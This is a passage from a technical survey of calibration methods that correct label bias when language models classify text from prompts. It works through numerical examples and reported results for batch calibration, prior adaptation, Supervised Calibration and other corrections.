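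The user doesn't need to know the exact shares. If 2% of the patients are sick, guessing 5% misplaces the threshold by 0.95 in log-odds, while assuming equal shares misplaces it by 3.89.

The demonstrations may also contain information about the shares. If somebody draws four reviews at random and three are positive, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for a person with no other knowledge, puts the share of positive reviews at (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. Some majority label bias is then reasonable, and a correction that assumes equal shares discards this information. But a prior of 67% would only change the labels of ambiguous reviews, whereas GPT-3 heavily favoured the majority label. If the prompt writer chose the mix deliberately, it provides no information about the shares.

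### Batch calibration

*Batch Calibration* proposes a method that avoids dummy inputs and their problems by treating the model's average output on real inputs as the bias.

1. Put each input from a batch of unlabelled texts into the same prompt, and record the logarithm of each label's probability.
2. Average these log scores over the batch, separately for each label.
3. Subtract each label's average from that label's score on every input.
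4. Answer with the label that has the highest result.

The inputs are the ones that the user wants to classify anyway, so the method needs no extra model runs. If they arrive over time, the user can keep a running average. After *n* batches of equal size, the next one updates it as follows:

new average = n / (n + 1) × old average + 1 / (n + 1) × average of the new batch

With one demonstration per class, batch calibration raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, and that of PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%. On average, it also beat calibration with either kind of dummy input. On QNLI, where calibrating with "N/A" had lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy by 24 points, batch calibration raised it by about one point, and raised PaLM 2-L's from 64.7% to 87.9%.

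The paper describes the gains as consistent. This is true of the small model, which improved on 12 tasks and stayed the same on one, but less so of the large model, PaLM 2-L, which improved on ten and got worse on three. One of those three, COPA, has only 100 test questions, and the loss was less than two questions on average. The other two are the paraphrase tasks.

Without demonstrations, the benefit to PaLM 2-S was small. Its average rose from 63.0% to 64.1% in a single run, but its accuracy on the entailment dataset CB fell from 85.7% to 67.9%, or from 48 to 38 correct answers out of 56.

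About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results. A rival method, prototypical calibration, needed more than 500. It sorts the model's outputs into one cluster per class and doesn't require the clusters to be the same size, so in principle it suits uneven classes better. But its results were unstable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it lowered PaLM 2-L's average accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across sets of demonstrations.

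Even if a task's two classes are equally common, about a third of random batches of ten inputs will contain at least seven from the same class. A running average reduces this problem as more inputs arrive, but it doesn't help if the classes are uneven across the whole stream.

A variant of the method multiplies the average by a strength before subtracting it. A strength of 0 means no calibration, and 1 means ordinary batch calibration. The researchers tried values between −5 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on 128 labelled examples per class. This raised PaLM 2-S's average score from 74.3% to 75.3%. With two labels, changing the strength only moves the threshold, so in that case the variant uses labelled data to search for the best threshold.

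### How an uneven batch misleads the average

Batch calibration assumes that an unbiased model's scores would average out evenly over the batch. In a made-up batch of reviews, 45% are positive with a log-odds of 1, another 45% are positive with a log-odds of 3, and 10% are negative with a log-odds of −2. The model classifies all of them correctly at a threshold of zero. The average log-odds is

0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.10 × (−2) = 1.6

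Subtracting 1.6 changes the three scores to −0.6, 1.4 and −3.6. The model now labels the first group "Negative", and its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. Its answers are much more balanced, with 45% "Positive" and 55% "Negative", even though 90% of the reviews are positive.

The model had no bias to correct, and the whole 1.6 comes from the mix of reviews. If half the batch had been negative and the other half split equally between the two positive groups, with the same scores, the average would have been zero and the method would have changed nothing. A model with a bias of 1.6 towards "Positive" would produce the same average on a balanced batch, so the average alone can't distinguish a biased model from an uneven batch.

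An uneven batch doesn't always do damage. Suppose the positive reviews average a log-odds of 2 and the negative ones −2. If 90% of the batch is positive, the threshold moves to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2, or 1.6. Only inputs that scored between 0 and 1.6 change label. If every positive review scored close to 2, none would change. The method does harm when many inputs from the common class have weak scores, as in the first example.

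### Do uneven classes explain the losses on paraphrases?

The paraphrase tasks are MRPC, which uses pairs of sentences from the news, and QQP, which uses pairs of questions from Quora. Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. The classes are uneven in both datasets, with paraphrases making up about 68% of the pairs in MRPC and about 37% in QQP. This imbalance may explain the losses, but that is an inference, because *Batch Calibration* doesn't connect the two.

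Results from learning the correction's strength give some support to the view that an unbiased model need not split evenly. Learning the strength helped PaLM 2-S most on CB (from 75.0% to 83.9%), MRPC (from 68.6% to 74.3%) and QQP (from 70.3% to 72.3%), all of which have uneven classes. Accuracy fell slightly on RTE, an entailment dataset with more evenly divided classes.

Better support comes from another model on the same task. Liusie and colleagues tested prior matching on FlanT5-large, an instruction-tuned Google model, without demonstrations. The method chooses weights so that the corrected label probabilities average to equal shares over unlabelled texts. They compared it with the best weights they could find using labels. On five tasks with balanced or nearly balanced classes, prior matching came within about one point of the best weights. On QQP, it reached 79.1%, against 82.3% for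 the best weights and 65.4% without correction. That 3.2-point shortfall is close to PaLM 2-L's loss of 3.0, although QQP may also differ from the other tasks in ways unrelated to its class shares.

The class shares can't be the whole explanation, because batch calibration helped PaLM 2-S on the same two datasets. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on MRPC and from 63.9% to 71.5% on QQP. PaLM 2-S had done worse than PaLM 2-L before calibration, so its original threshold may have been further off than the one batch calibration gave it. PaLM 2-L had less to gain and could more easily lose accuracy. But this doesn't explain why PaLM 2-S, without demonstrations, started at only 60.2% on QQP and still fell to 56.2%.

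A direct test would be to run PaLM 2-L on equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases and see whether the losses disappeared. Even if they did, batch calibration would have other weaknesses. The test sets in *TriCalRAG* were split equally between the two classes, yet 12 of the 24 set-ups were lopsided after batch calibration, compared with 11 before.

### Using the real class shares

The obvious remedy is to put the real shares back into the formula. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, proposed this two months before batch calibration appeared. They call it prior adaptation:

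corrected probability ∝ model's probability × real share / model's assumed share

They estimate the assumed share by averaging the model's probabilities over unlabelled texts from the task. For the real share, the user supplies an estimate or, if there is none, uses equal shares. They point out that contextual calibration is a special case of this formula.

Averaging probabilities gives a slightly different result from averaging log scores. In the made-up batch with 90% positive reviews, the average probability of "Positive" is 77%, which is a log-odds of 1.21. The table shows what each correction does to that batch.

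| Correction | Change to each log-odds | New scores of the three groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1, 3, −2 | 100% |
| Batch calibration | −1.60 | −0.60, 1.40, −3.60 | 55% |
| Prior adaptation, equal shares | −1.21 | −0.21, 1.79, −3.21 | 55% |
| Prior adaptation, real shares | +0.99 | 1.99, 3.99, −1.01 | 100% |

With the real shares, the correction pushes scores in the opposite direction, because the model's average of 77% is below the true 90%.

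Estienne and colleagues tested the method on four datasets using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. With 600 unlabelled texts, it consistently beat contextual calibration, even when the target was equal shares. Using the real shares improved results further on TREC, the only one of the four datasets with clearly uneven classes. About 28% of TREC's test questions call for a description and 2% are about an abbreviation. A target of equal shares treats these two classes as equally likely, although description questions are about 14 times as common.

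Estienne and colleagues estimated the class shares by counting labels in a sample of the training data. When the sample had only 40 examples, the estimated shares usually gave worse results than equal ones. On DBPedia, estimates from fewer than 80 examples, too few for its 14 classes, made the model less accurate than it was without correction. Counting labels also undermines a method meant to work without them, though a clinic or a moderation team may already know roughly how common each class is.

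*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) enforces the class shares on the answers themselves. It labels a whole batch at once, choosing the assignment with the highest total log-probability among those that give each label its set share. In the paper's example, a model gives the second of two classes a probability of 0.6 for one input and 0.9 for another. Ordinarily, both inputs would get the second label. If the shares are equal, the first input gets the first label instead, because its probability for the second label is lower.

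Shin and colleagues proved that the method gives the best possible answers if the shares are right, only the shares have changed since training, and the model was well calibrated in the statistical sense for its training data. In their tests on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the method raised average accuracy on four text datasets by 15.5 points when given the true shares. The largest gain was on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where accuracy rose from 48.4% to 81.4%. With shares estimated from ten labelled examples per class, it reached only 55.8%.

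The 81.4% figure may also exaggerate what BERT can do. If 90% of comments are harmless, somebody who labels a random 90% "harmless" and the rest "toxic" will be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Supplying the true shares can therefore raise a model's accuracy a great deal even if the model cannot recognise toxic comments.

### Estimating the shares from unlabelled texts

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the two standard ways to estimate class shares when the new inputs are unlabelled. One uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. At the clinic, the imaginary classifier called 11.6% of patients sick. If it finds 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, the true share of sick patients is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2%. Measuring those error rates requires labelled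 examples, but they need not come from the new batch.

The other way is expectation maximisation, or EM. It starts with a guess at the shares, corrects every probability accordingly, averages the corrected probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are already reasonably accurate. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, later papers rarely mention this assumption.

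*Generative Calibration* tried both ways of estimating class shares on prompted models. The estimates were extremely unstable and often left accuracy well below the uncalibrated model's, especially on tasks with many labels, such as DBPedia. The researchers went back to assuming equal shares, which they list as their method's main limitation because real classes are often uneven.

EM is also harder to apply to prompted models because it requires the class shares built into the classifier's predictions. For a trained classifier, these are the shares in its training data, but a prompted model has no such data for the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* instead uses the model's average output on a set of unlabelled development texts, which it calls the implicit prior. EM can then estimate how the shares in a new batch differ from those in the development texts.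 It can't show whether the model was biased on the development texts, because a new batch with the same mix would produce the same average and EM would make no correction.

That starting bias can be large even in models from 2026. On financial sentiment, the untrained models in the study put between 17% and 38% of the total probability on the wrong labels. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, every untrained model had an implicit prior close to the true class shares, with at most 3.3% of the probability on the wrong labels.

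The study then resampled the test sets to change the class shares and applied EM to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. EM lowered Jev's expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech, but had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating Jev on labelled examples lowered the error much further.

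## Is the bias the same for every input?

Contextual calibration measures the bias once for each prompt and then corrects every input by the same amount. Domain-context calibration, batch calibration and prior adaptation do this too, differing only in how they calculate the amount. All of them rely on the third premise, that the bias is the same for every input. If the bias varies, a fixed correction can still help, but only up to a limit.

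### What a fixed correction can't change

With two labels, the limit is easy to prove. Write *s*(*x*) for the log-odds of "Positive" on input *x*, and *c* for the correction. Suppose one review scores higher than another, so that *s*(*x*₁) > *s*(*x*₂). Subtracting *c* from both sides gives

s(x₁) − c > s(x₂) − c

The first review still ranks above the second, whatever the value of *c*. The model now answers "Positive" when *s*(*x*) is above *c*, so choosing a correction means choosing where to split the ranking. If a negative review ranks above a positive one, every split gets at least one of them wrong. In nine of the 45 lopsided cases that Guo and Yuan tried to correct, the log-odds held no usable information about the input, so no split could restore accuracy.

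Multiplying the log-odds by a positive number doesn't help either. If *a* is positive, *a* × *s*(*x*) + *b* is above zero exactly when *s*(*x*) is above −*b*/*a*, so the rule is still a single cut on *s*(*x*). A negative *a* reverses the order of the inputs. Scaling can help more with three or more labels, because stretching one label's scores can change which label comes first on some inputs and not on others.

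### Rotation or shift?

*Batch Calibration* describes contextual calibration as rotating the decision boundary, while other papers describe it as only shifting the boundary. Both descriptions are right because they refer to different graphs.

Put the probability of "Negative" on the horizontal axis and that of "Positive" on the vertical one. Without calibration, the boundary is the line where the two are equal, which leaves the origin at 45 degrees. Dividing by the reference probabilities from the earlier example, 0.618 and 0.382, moves the boundary to

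P(Positive) = 1.62 × P(Negative)

This line also passes through the origin, but at 58 degrees, so the boundary has rotated by 13 degrees. If the axes show the logarithms of the same probabilities, the equation becomes

ln P(Positive) = ln P(Negative) + 0.48

The new boundary is parallel to the old one and 0.48 higher. The inputs keep the same ranking, even when the change is called a "rotation", because the algebra is the same in both graphs.

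With two labels, division and subtraction agree only because the probabilities have been rescaled to add up to one, and without that step they can disagree. Suppose the model assigns "Positive" 6.18% and "Negative" 3.82% of the total probability when the input is "N/A", and 0.6% and 0.3% when the input is a review. Division favours "Positive", because the ratio of "Positive" to "Negative" has risen from 1.62 to 2. Subtraction favours "Negative", because the probability of "Positive" has fallen by more percentage points.

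### A fixed error and one that depends on the input

Gundem, Dong and colleagues, in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, apply Bayes' rule twice, once to the true probabilities and once to the model's. The difference between the two sets of log-odds then splits into two terms:

true log-odds = model's log-odds + F + D(x)

F = ln( real odds of the classes / odds that the model assumes )

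D(x) = ln( true likelihood ratio of x / model's likelihood ratio of x )

The first term, *F*, is the correction that prior adaptation makes for class shares, and it is the same for every input. The second term, *D*(*x*), corrects how the model weighs the text as evidence for each class. Suppose a review calls a thriller "unpredictable". If such a review is twice as probable among positive reviews as among negative ones, but the model treats it as four times as probable among negative ones, *D* is ln(2 × 4), or 2.08. *D* is zero for a review whose evidence the model weighs correctly, so no single offset can correct both reviews.

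Contextual calibration addresses only *F*, and even for *F* it assumes equal class shares. The third premise is in effect that *D* is zero, or at least the same for every input.

Measurements on models that read images and text suggest that this is literally false but sometimes harmless. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked such models yes-or-no questions about pictures, then repeated the questions with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia in the prompt. A straight line described the change in the log-odds of "yes" fairly well:

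log-odds with the passage ≈ a × log-odds without it + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B on four benchmarks, *a* was between 0.48 and 0.62 and *b* between −0.92 and −1.61. The researchers attribute this to the passage taking up part of a fixed total of attention, which weakens the picture's influence and adds the passage's own.

On one benchmark, LLaVA's line had a slope of 0.55 and an offset of −1.05. A log-odds of 4 therefore falls by 2.85 to 1.15, while a log-odds of 1 falls by 1.50 to −0.50, so the bias isn't the same for every input. If the line were exact, adding 1.05 to every score would still restore all the original answers, because the slope is positive. But the line explained between 74% and 90% of the variance in these tests, and the remaining scatter can reorder the inputs, which adding a constant can't undo.

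### Learning a slope from the demonstrations

Gundem and colleagues propose a method called Supervised Calibration, which learns a slope as well as an offset. They pick one class as a reference and correct the log-odds of every other class against it:

corrected log-odds = slope × model's log-odds + offset

A task with five labels therefore has four slopes and four offsets. Contextual calibration is the special case in which every slope is 1 and the offsets come from the dummy input.

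The method has to learn the slopes and offsets from labelled examples. The only ones available are the demonstrations, so it makes practice cases by leaving some of them out of the prompt. With four demonstrations, it might put two in a shorter prompt, ask the model to label the other two, and record the log-odds next to the known labels. The 12 possible ordered pairs each leave two texts to label, giving 24 practice cases. Logistic regression then finds the slopes and offsets that make the known labels most probable.

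Three of eight demonstrations can form 336 ordered prompts, and each leaves five texts to practice on, which makes 1,680 practice cases from only eight texts. The method has two safeguards against overfitting. One penalizes corrections that give the same text different answers when the demonstrations around it change. The other, the "trust region", limits how far the slope and offset may move from 1 and 0, and is stricter when the model did well on the practice cases.

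For two labels, the trust region translates into a limit on the threshold. The method treats the offset and slope as a vector and limits its angle from the vector for no correction. If the model got at least 90% of the practice cases right, the angle can be at most 20 degrees, so the threshold can move by at most 0.36 in log-odds. At 70% to 90%, the limit is 45 degrees, and the threshold can move by up to 1. At 50% to 70%, the threshold can go anywhere, but the slope can't be negative. The method can reverse the model's ranking only if accuracy is below 50%.

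To classify a new input, the method averages the corrected answers over many shorter prompts made from the same demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, labelling 256 texts took 43 to 260 seconds, depending on the number of prompts, compared with 11 seconds for the fixed corrections. Learning the slopes and offsets took another eight minutes.

### When low accuracy means a reversed ranking

Gundem and colleagues show why a negative slope is useful with a two-label task on which the model is 30% accurate. Shifting the threshold raises accuracy to 50% at most, but also using a negative slope to reverse the decisions raises it to 80%.

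In the example below, model A produces these figures on ten imaginary reviews, five positive (P) and five negative (N). For both models, log-odds increase from left to right and the bar marks zero, so the model labels every review to the right of the bar positive.

```
Model A:   P P P N | P N N P N N
Model B:   P P | N N N N N P P P
```

Model A gets three reviews right, one to the left of the bar and two to the right. Moving the bar gives at most five correct answers, and only when every review gets the same label. But labeling the five lowest reviews positive and the five highest negative gives eight correct answers.

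Model B is also 30% accurate, and here a shift is enough. Moving the bar five places to the right gives eight correct answers, whereas reversing the ranking gives seven at best. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's ranking is backwards. Distinguishing A from B requires labelled examples, which contextual calibration cannot use.

### Results on nine datasets

Gundem and colleagues tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, each with about seven billion parameters. The nine datasets covered sentiment, topic, question type, emotion, hate speech and subjectivity. The table shows macro-F1 scores (0 to 100) with eight demonstrations, averaged over the three models and grouped by number of labels.

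| Tasks | No calibration | Contextual | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels (4 datasets) | 65.2 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Three or more labels (5 datasets) | 49.6 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 65.2 |

The rows differ as the algebra predicts. With two labels, a slope adds nothing unless it is negative, and batch calibration gained 9.5 points to Supervised Calibration's 11.6. With three or more labels, batch calibration gained nothing on average, while Supervised Calibration gained nearly 16 points. Some of Supervised Calibration's advantage may come from averaging over many prompts, which the other methods did not do.

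Contextual calibration did worse than no calibration in both groups. On hate speech, it led all three models to give every tweet the rarer label. Without calibration, Qwen2 had given every tweet the more common label, so its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 38.7%.

The most striking gain was on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews with five labels from "terrible" to "great". Supervised Calibration raised Qwen2's accuracy from 24.3% to 43.5%, while each of the fixed corrections left it about the same. The researchers attribute the gain to the method's ability to reverse a decision. In the comparison between the second-lowest class and the lowest, the average slope was negative (−0.19) and the average offset was −1.29.

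With a slope of −0.19, the correction comes closer to ignoring the model's preference than to reversing it. If the model's log-odds between the two classes rise from −2 to 2, the corrected value falls only from −0.91 to −1.67, and both values favor the lowest class. The correction seems to have discarded a distinction that Qwen2 was making badly, which a fixed offset can't do.

Fixing all the slopes at 1 lowered Qwen2's accuracy to 22.3%, so the slopes were clearly important to the method's success. But a different shift might have worked, since an offset of zero would have been at least as good as the one the method learned. Also on SST-5, contextual calibration raised Llama-2's accuracy from 23.1% to 50.1% and Mistral's from 23.1% to 54.2%. Both results beat Supervised Calibration on accuracy, though not on macro-F1. For those two models, much of the problem was a misplaced threshold, as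 with model B.

The best method overall also depends on the metric. Supervised Calibration had the highest average macro-F1 for every model and number of demonstrations. With four demonstrations, however, batch calibration had higher average accuracy on Qwen2 and Llama-2, and Mistral was most accurate with no calibration.

### Can eight examples justify a reversal?

A negative slope is a drastic correction, and a handful of examples can suggest one by chance. If a model is right about 60% of the texts in a two-label task, there is a 17% chance that it will get fewer than half of eight texts right. At 70%, the chance is still 6%. These figures assume that whether the model is right about a text doesn't depend on the demonstrations around it. If it did get fewer than half right, the trust region would permit a reversal, and the method would fit its slope to the same unrepresentative texts.

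Gundem and colleagues acknowledge that learning twice as many numbers increases the error from a small sample, and they confirmed this risk in a test of the safeguards. Accuracy was 75.9% without calibration, 72.9% with learned slopes and no safeguards, and 78.8% with both safeguards. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in statistical calibration, where more flexible corrections use examples less efficiently than temperature scaling.

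The safeguards don't always work. On hate speech with four demonstrations, Supervised Calibration lowered Mistral's accuracy from 56.9% to 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across sets of demonstrations. The method may have reversed a sound ranking for some sets, which could explain the wide spread, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this. With eight demonstrations, the method raised accuracy from 60.9% to 70.4%. With 16, it raised accuracy from 48.7% to 74.2%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

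Stronger models have less bias to correct. On news topics with four examples, the method lowered the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Llama from 82.6% to 78.1% and raised that of the 13-billion-parameter version from 87.2% to 88.1%. A shift is therefore usually safer with four examples, while a learned slope is often worth the extra computation with 16 examples and several labels.

### Prompts that change with every query

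The third premise also fails when each input comes with its own demonstrations. Many systems search a collection of labelled examples for those most similar to the input, so every prompt is different. Contextual calibration could measure the bias separately for each prompt, but that would take three extra model runs per input.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the bias from the model's normal run on the prompt, without any extra runs. As the model processes the prompt, it assigns a probability to each demonstration's label just before the label appears. The negative logarithm of this probability is the "surprise". A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and a label with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30.

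The researchers tested whether a surprising label changes the model's expectations more than a predictable one by adding different demonstrations to a fixed prompt on four two-label tasks. The more surprising a positive demonstration was, the more the model favoured the positive class afterwards, and negative demonstrations had the opposite effect. Overall, the model also tended to move away from the label of the latest demonstration, which fits the "brakes" that Gao and Gao found in other Qwen models.

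Surprise Calibration passes the sequence of surprises to a small neural network, trained on labelled inputs, that predicts an offset for each label. The offsets are fixed for any one prompt but differ between prompts, so they can change how the inputs rank against each other.

The main tests covered eight datasets and used three demonstrations per prompt, chosen for the words they shared with the input. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

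| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Contextual calibration, repeated for each prompt | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Batch calibration, one offset for all prompts | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Batch calibration, repeated for each prompt | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| Surprise Calibration | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Surprise Calibration did best, but this is only modest evidence that the bias varies in a way worth tracking. Repeating batch calibration for each prompt was no better than using one offset for all prompts. Surprise Calibration also used labelled training data, unlike contextual and batch calibration. Linear probe calibration, which learned from the same amount of labelled data, came within two points of it on both models.

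The surprises themselves may not be the main source of the gain. Tan and colleagues kept only the sign of each surprise, which shows which class a demonstration belonged to. Accuracy changed by less than one point on four datasets (one sentiment, one paraphrase and two entailment), and it rose on one of them. The network may be learning mostly from which labels appear in the prompt and in what order.

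### Replacing the decision rule

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, assign labels by cluster instead of choosing the label with the highest corrected probability. Their clustering method, prototypical calibration, gave unstable results in the tests of batch calibration. It fits a bell-shaped curve to each cluster, matches the clusters to the labels as well as possible overall, and gives each new input the label of the cluster that fits it best. Across nine datasets and five models with 0.8 to 176 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy by 13 points over no calibration and by 6 over contextual calibration.

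Clusters of different widths can produce more than one threshold. Suppose the positive cluster is centred on a log-odds of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the negative cluster on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A review that scores 2 is labelled "Positive", but one that scores 4 is labelled "Negative" because the wider negative cluster fits it better. This flexibility occasionally helps, but it can produce absurd answers if the clusters are wrong, and *Batch Calibration* reports that the curved boundaries tend to overfit. The method also can't detect a reversed ranking, because it uses the model's probabilities to identify which cluster is positive.

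Linear probe calibration keeps the formula from *Calibrate Before Use* but learns W and *b* from labelled examples. *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (Abbas, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) allows W to be any matrix, so the score for one label can depend on the probabilities of the others. With two labels, this is again equivalent to setting a threshold on one label's probability and possibly swapping which label is predicted on each side of it.

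In their most useful experiment, they compared two ways of using ten extra labelled examples. With four demonstrations on SST-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 was 66.3% accurate, or 78.9% with contextual calibration. Adding the ten examples to the prompt as demonstrations gave 68.9% without contextual calibration and 75.9% with it. Using them to learn the correction gave 86.2%. The learned correction also did best on the other two datasets in this comparison, though they tuned its settings for each experiment, which itself requires labelled data.

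Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) go further and ignore the label names' probabilities in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*. Before a model computes its logits, it represents the whole prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called the last hidden state. The two label names determine a single direction, and their log-odds measures the state only along that direction. If positive and negative reviews differ mainly in some other direction, the log-odds misses most of the difference.

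Hidden Calibration averages the hidden states of labelled examples from each class and gives a new input the label of the nearest average. With 16 examples per class, it improved macro-F1 by about 20% over the strongest alternative, across six models and ten datasets. Applying the same nearest-average rule to the probabilities of the whole vocabulary worked less well, so the hidden states contain information about the classes that is harder to use from the output probabilities.

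Contextual calibration also shifts the boundary among the hidden states without rotating it, because the log-odds is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and dividing the probabilities by constants only adds a constant to that sum. Cho and colleagues draw the boundary as slightly rotated, which overstates what the method can do. Hidden Calibration can repair a ranking that contextual calibration can't, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internal states, which commercial services usually don't provide.

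### Does calibration help a model learn new labels?

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, object that earlier papers never tested whether calibration helps a model learn the labels' meaning from the demonstrations. A model may instead rely on its existing associations with the demonstration texts, which they call the demonstration shortcut.

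They showed this with GPT-J and news articles. Each prompt had one demonstration for each of four topics, always in the same order. When all four articles were related to business, including those labelled "world" and "sports", the model gave "business" an average probability of 0.34 on a test set with equal numbers of each topic. When the articles leaned towards sport, it gave "sports" an average of 0.30. Neither majority label bias nor recency bias can explain the difference, because the prompts had the same labels in the same order.

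In-Context Calibration corrects the bias by using the demonstrations as dummy inputs. The model classifies each demonstration's text without its label, once as written and once with the words shuffled, using the other demonstrations as the prompt. The method then averages all these label probabilities to get the reference distribution.

To test whether the model learned from the demonstrations, the researchers replaced the label names with arbitrary numbers, whose meaning it could find nowhere else. On 27 datasets, In-Context Calibration raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.40 to 0.49, while a variant that used "N/A" instead of the shuffled texts lowered it to 0.38. With the ordinary label names, GPT-J scored 0.48 without calibration, 0.60 with In-Context Calibration and 0.49 with the "N/A" variant.

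The objection is fair, but it also applies to In-Context Calibration. The method divides by one reference distribution per prompt, so with two labels it can only move the threshold. A higher score with arbitrary numbers means that the correction revealed something the model had already learned from the demonstrations and that the old threshold had hidden.

The same limit matters when the demonstrations contradict the usual meanings of the labels. Jang and colleagues also tested shuffled label names, for example with sports articles labelled "world", and their method did better than the other corrections. But if two labels are swapped and the model keeps ranking texts by the old meanings, no fixed correction can make it follow the new ones. A negative slope, estimated from the demonstrations, could still produce the right answers by reversing the ranking. Gundem and colleagues did not test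 their method on swapped labels.

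## Does better accuracy mean that the bias is gone?

Better accuracy is not a reliable sign that the bias is gone, although the fourth premise treats it as one. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across all classes, so it can rise while a model still favours one label, or after it has begun to favour another.

### Removing a bias or reversing it

Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of the positive reviews and 55% of the negative ones in a test set with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 75%, and it answers "Positive" 70% of the time. After a correction, it correctly classifies 55% of the positive reviews and 95% of the negative ones. Accuracy is still 75%, but the model now answers "Negative" 70% of the time, so the correction has reversed the bias without reducing it.

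This happens when the correction is about twice as large as it should be. If the log-odds within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, subtracting 1.52 from every score produces this reversal. Subtracting half as much, 0.76, removes the bias and gives 81% accuracy in both classes. Subtracting 1.40 raises overall accuracy slightly, to 77%, but the model then gets 60% of positive reviews and 94% of negative ones right. Someone looking only at overall accuracy would count this as a small success, even though the model now favours "Negative" nearly as strongly as it used to favour "Positive".

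### Two measures of label bias

Reif and Schwartz objected that researchers were judging corrections for label bias by performance alone, and proposed two direct measures. The bias score compares the model's average label probabilities with an even split. For *N* labels:

bias score = ½ × the sum over all labels *y* of | average P(*y*) − 1/*N* |

If "Positive" has an average probability of 0.55 and "Negative" 0.45, the score is 0.05. Averaging the probabilities within each true class, and then across the classes, keeps uneven class sizes from distorting the result.

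The relative standard deviation, or RSD, looks at the answers instead of the probabilities:

RSD = √( average over the classes of (class accuracy − overall accuracy)² ) / overall accuracy

In the example, each class accuracy is 0.20 away from the overall accuracy of 0.75, so the RSD is 0.20 / 0.75, or 0.27. The table gives the RSD for each correction above and for a coin toss.

| Imaginary model | Positive reviews right | Negative reviews right | Accuracy | "Positive" answers | RSD |
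|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 95% | 55% | 75% | 70% | 0.27 |
| After subtracting 0.76 | 81% | 81% | 81% | 50% | 0 |
| After subtracting 1.40 | 60% | 94% | 77% | 33% | 0.22 |
| After subtracting 1.52 | 55% | 95% | 75% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The RSD is the same before and after the reversal because neither measure records which label the model favours. It is also zero for the coin toss, so a perfect RSD doesn't mean that the model can do the task. Its scale also depends on the number of labels. If the classes are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1 with two labels, 1.7 with four and 3.6 with 14.

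The two measures can give very different results. A model that gives "Positive" a probability of 0.51 for every review has a bias score of only 0.01, but its RSD is 1 because it never answers "Negative". Another model might give "Positive" 0.99 for every positive review and 0.40 for every negative one. It classifies them all correctly, so its RSD is zero, but its average probability for "Positive" is about 0.70, so its bias score is about 0.20. Reif and Schwartz call this second bias hidden and warn that it could cause errors on harder inputs. They recommend reporting both measures.

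### Bias in ten models on 279 tasks

The tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions, and included sentiment analysis, toxic language detection and multiple-choice questions. The ten models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). With at most two demonstrations, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base versions were around 0.9. On a balanced task with two labels, an RSD of 0.9 is close to always giving the same answer. Eight demonstrations lowered the RSD to about 0.4 in the better models, and adding more hardly helped.

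The next table gives averages over all the tasks with eight demonstrations and no calibration.

| Model | F1 | RSD | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2 13B, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.085 |

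Instruction tuning improved F1 and RSD in all three pairs but made the bias score worse. Reif and Schwartz infer that the tuned models became more confident about some classes than others, and that a subtler bias remained.

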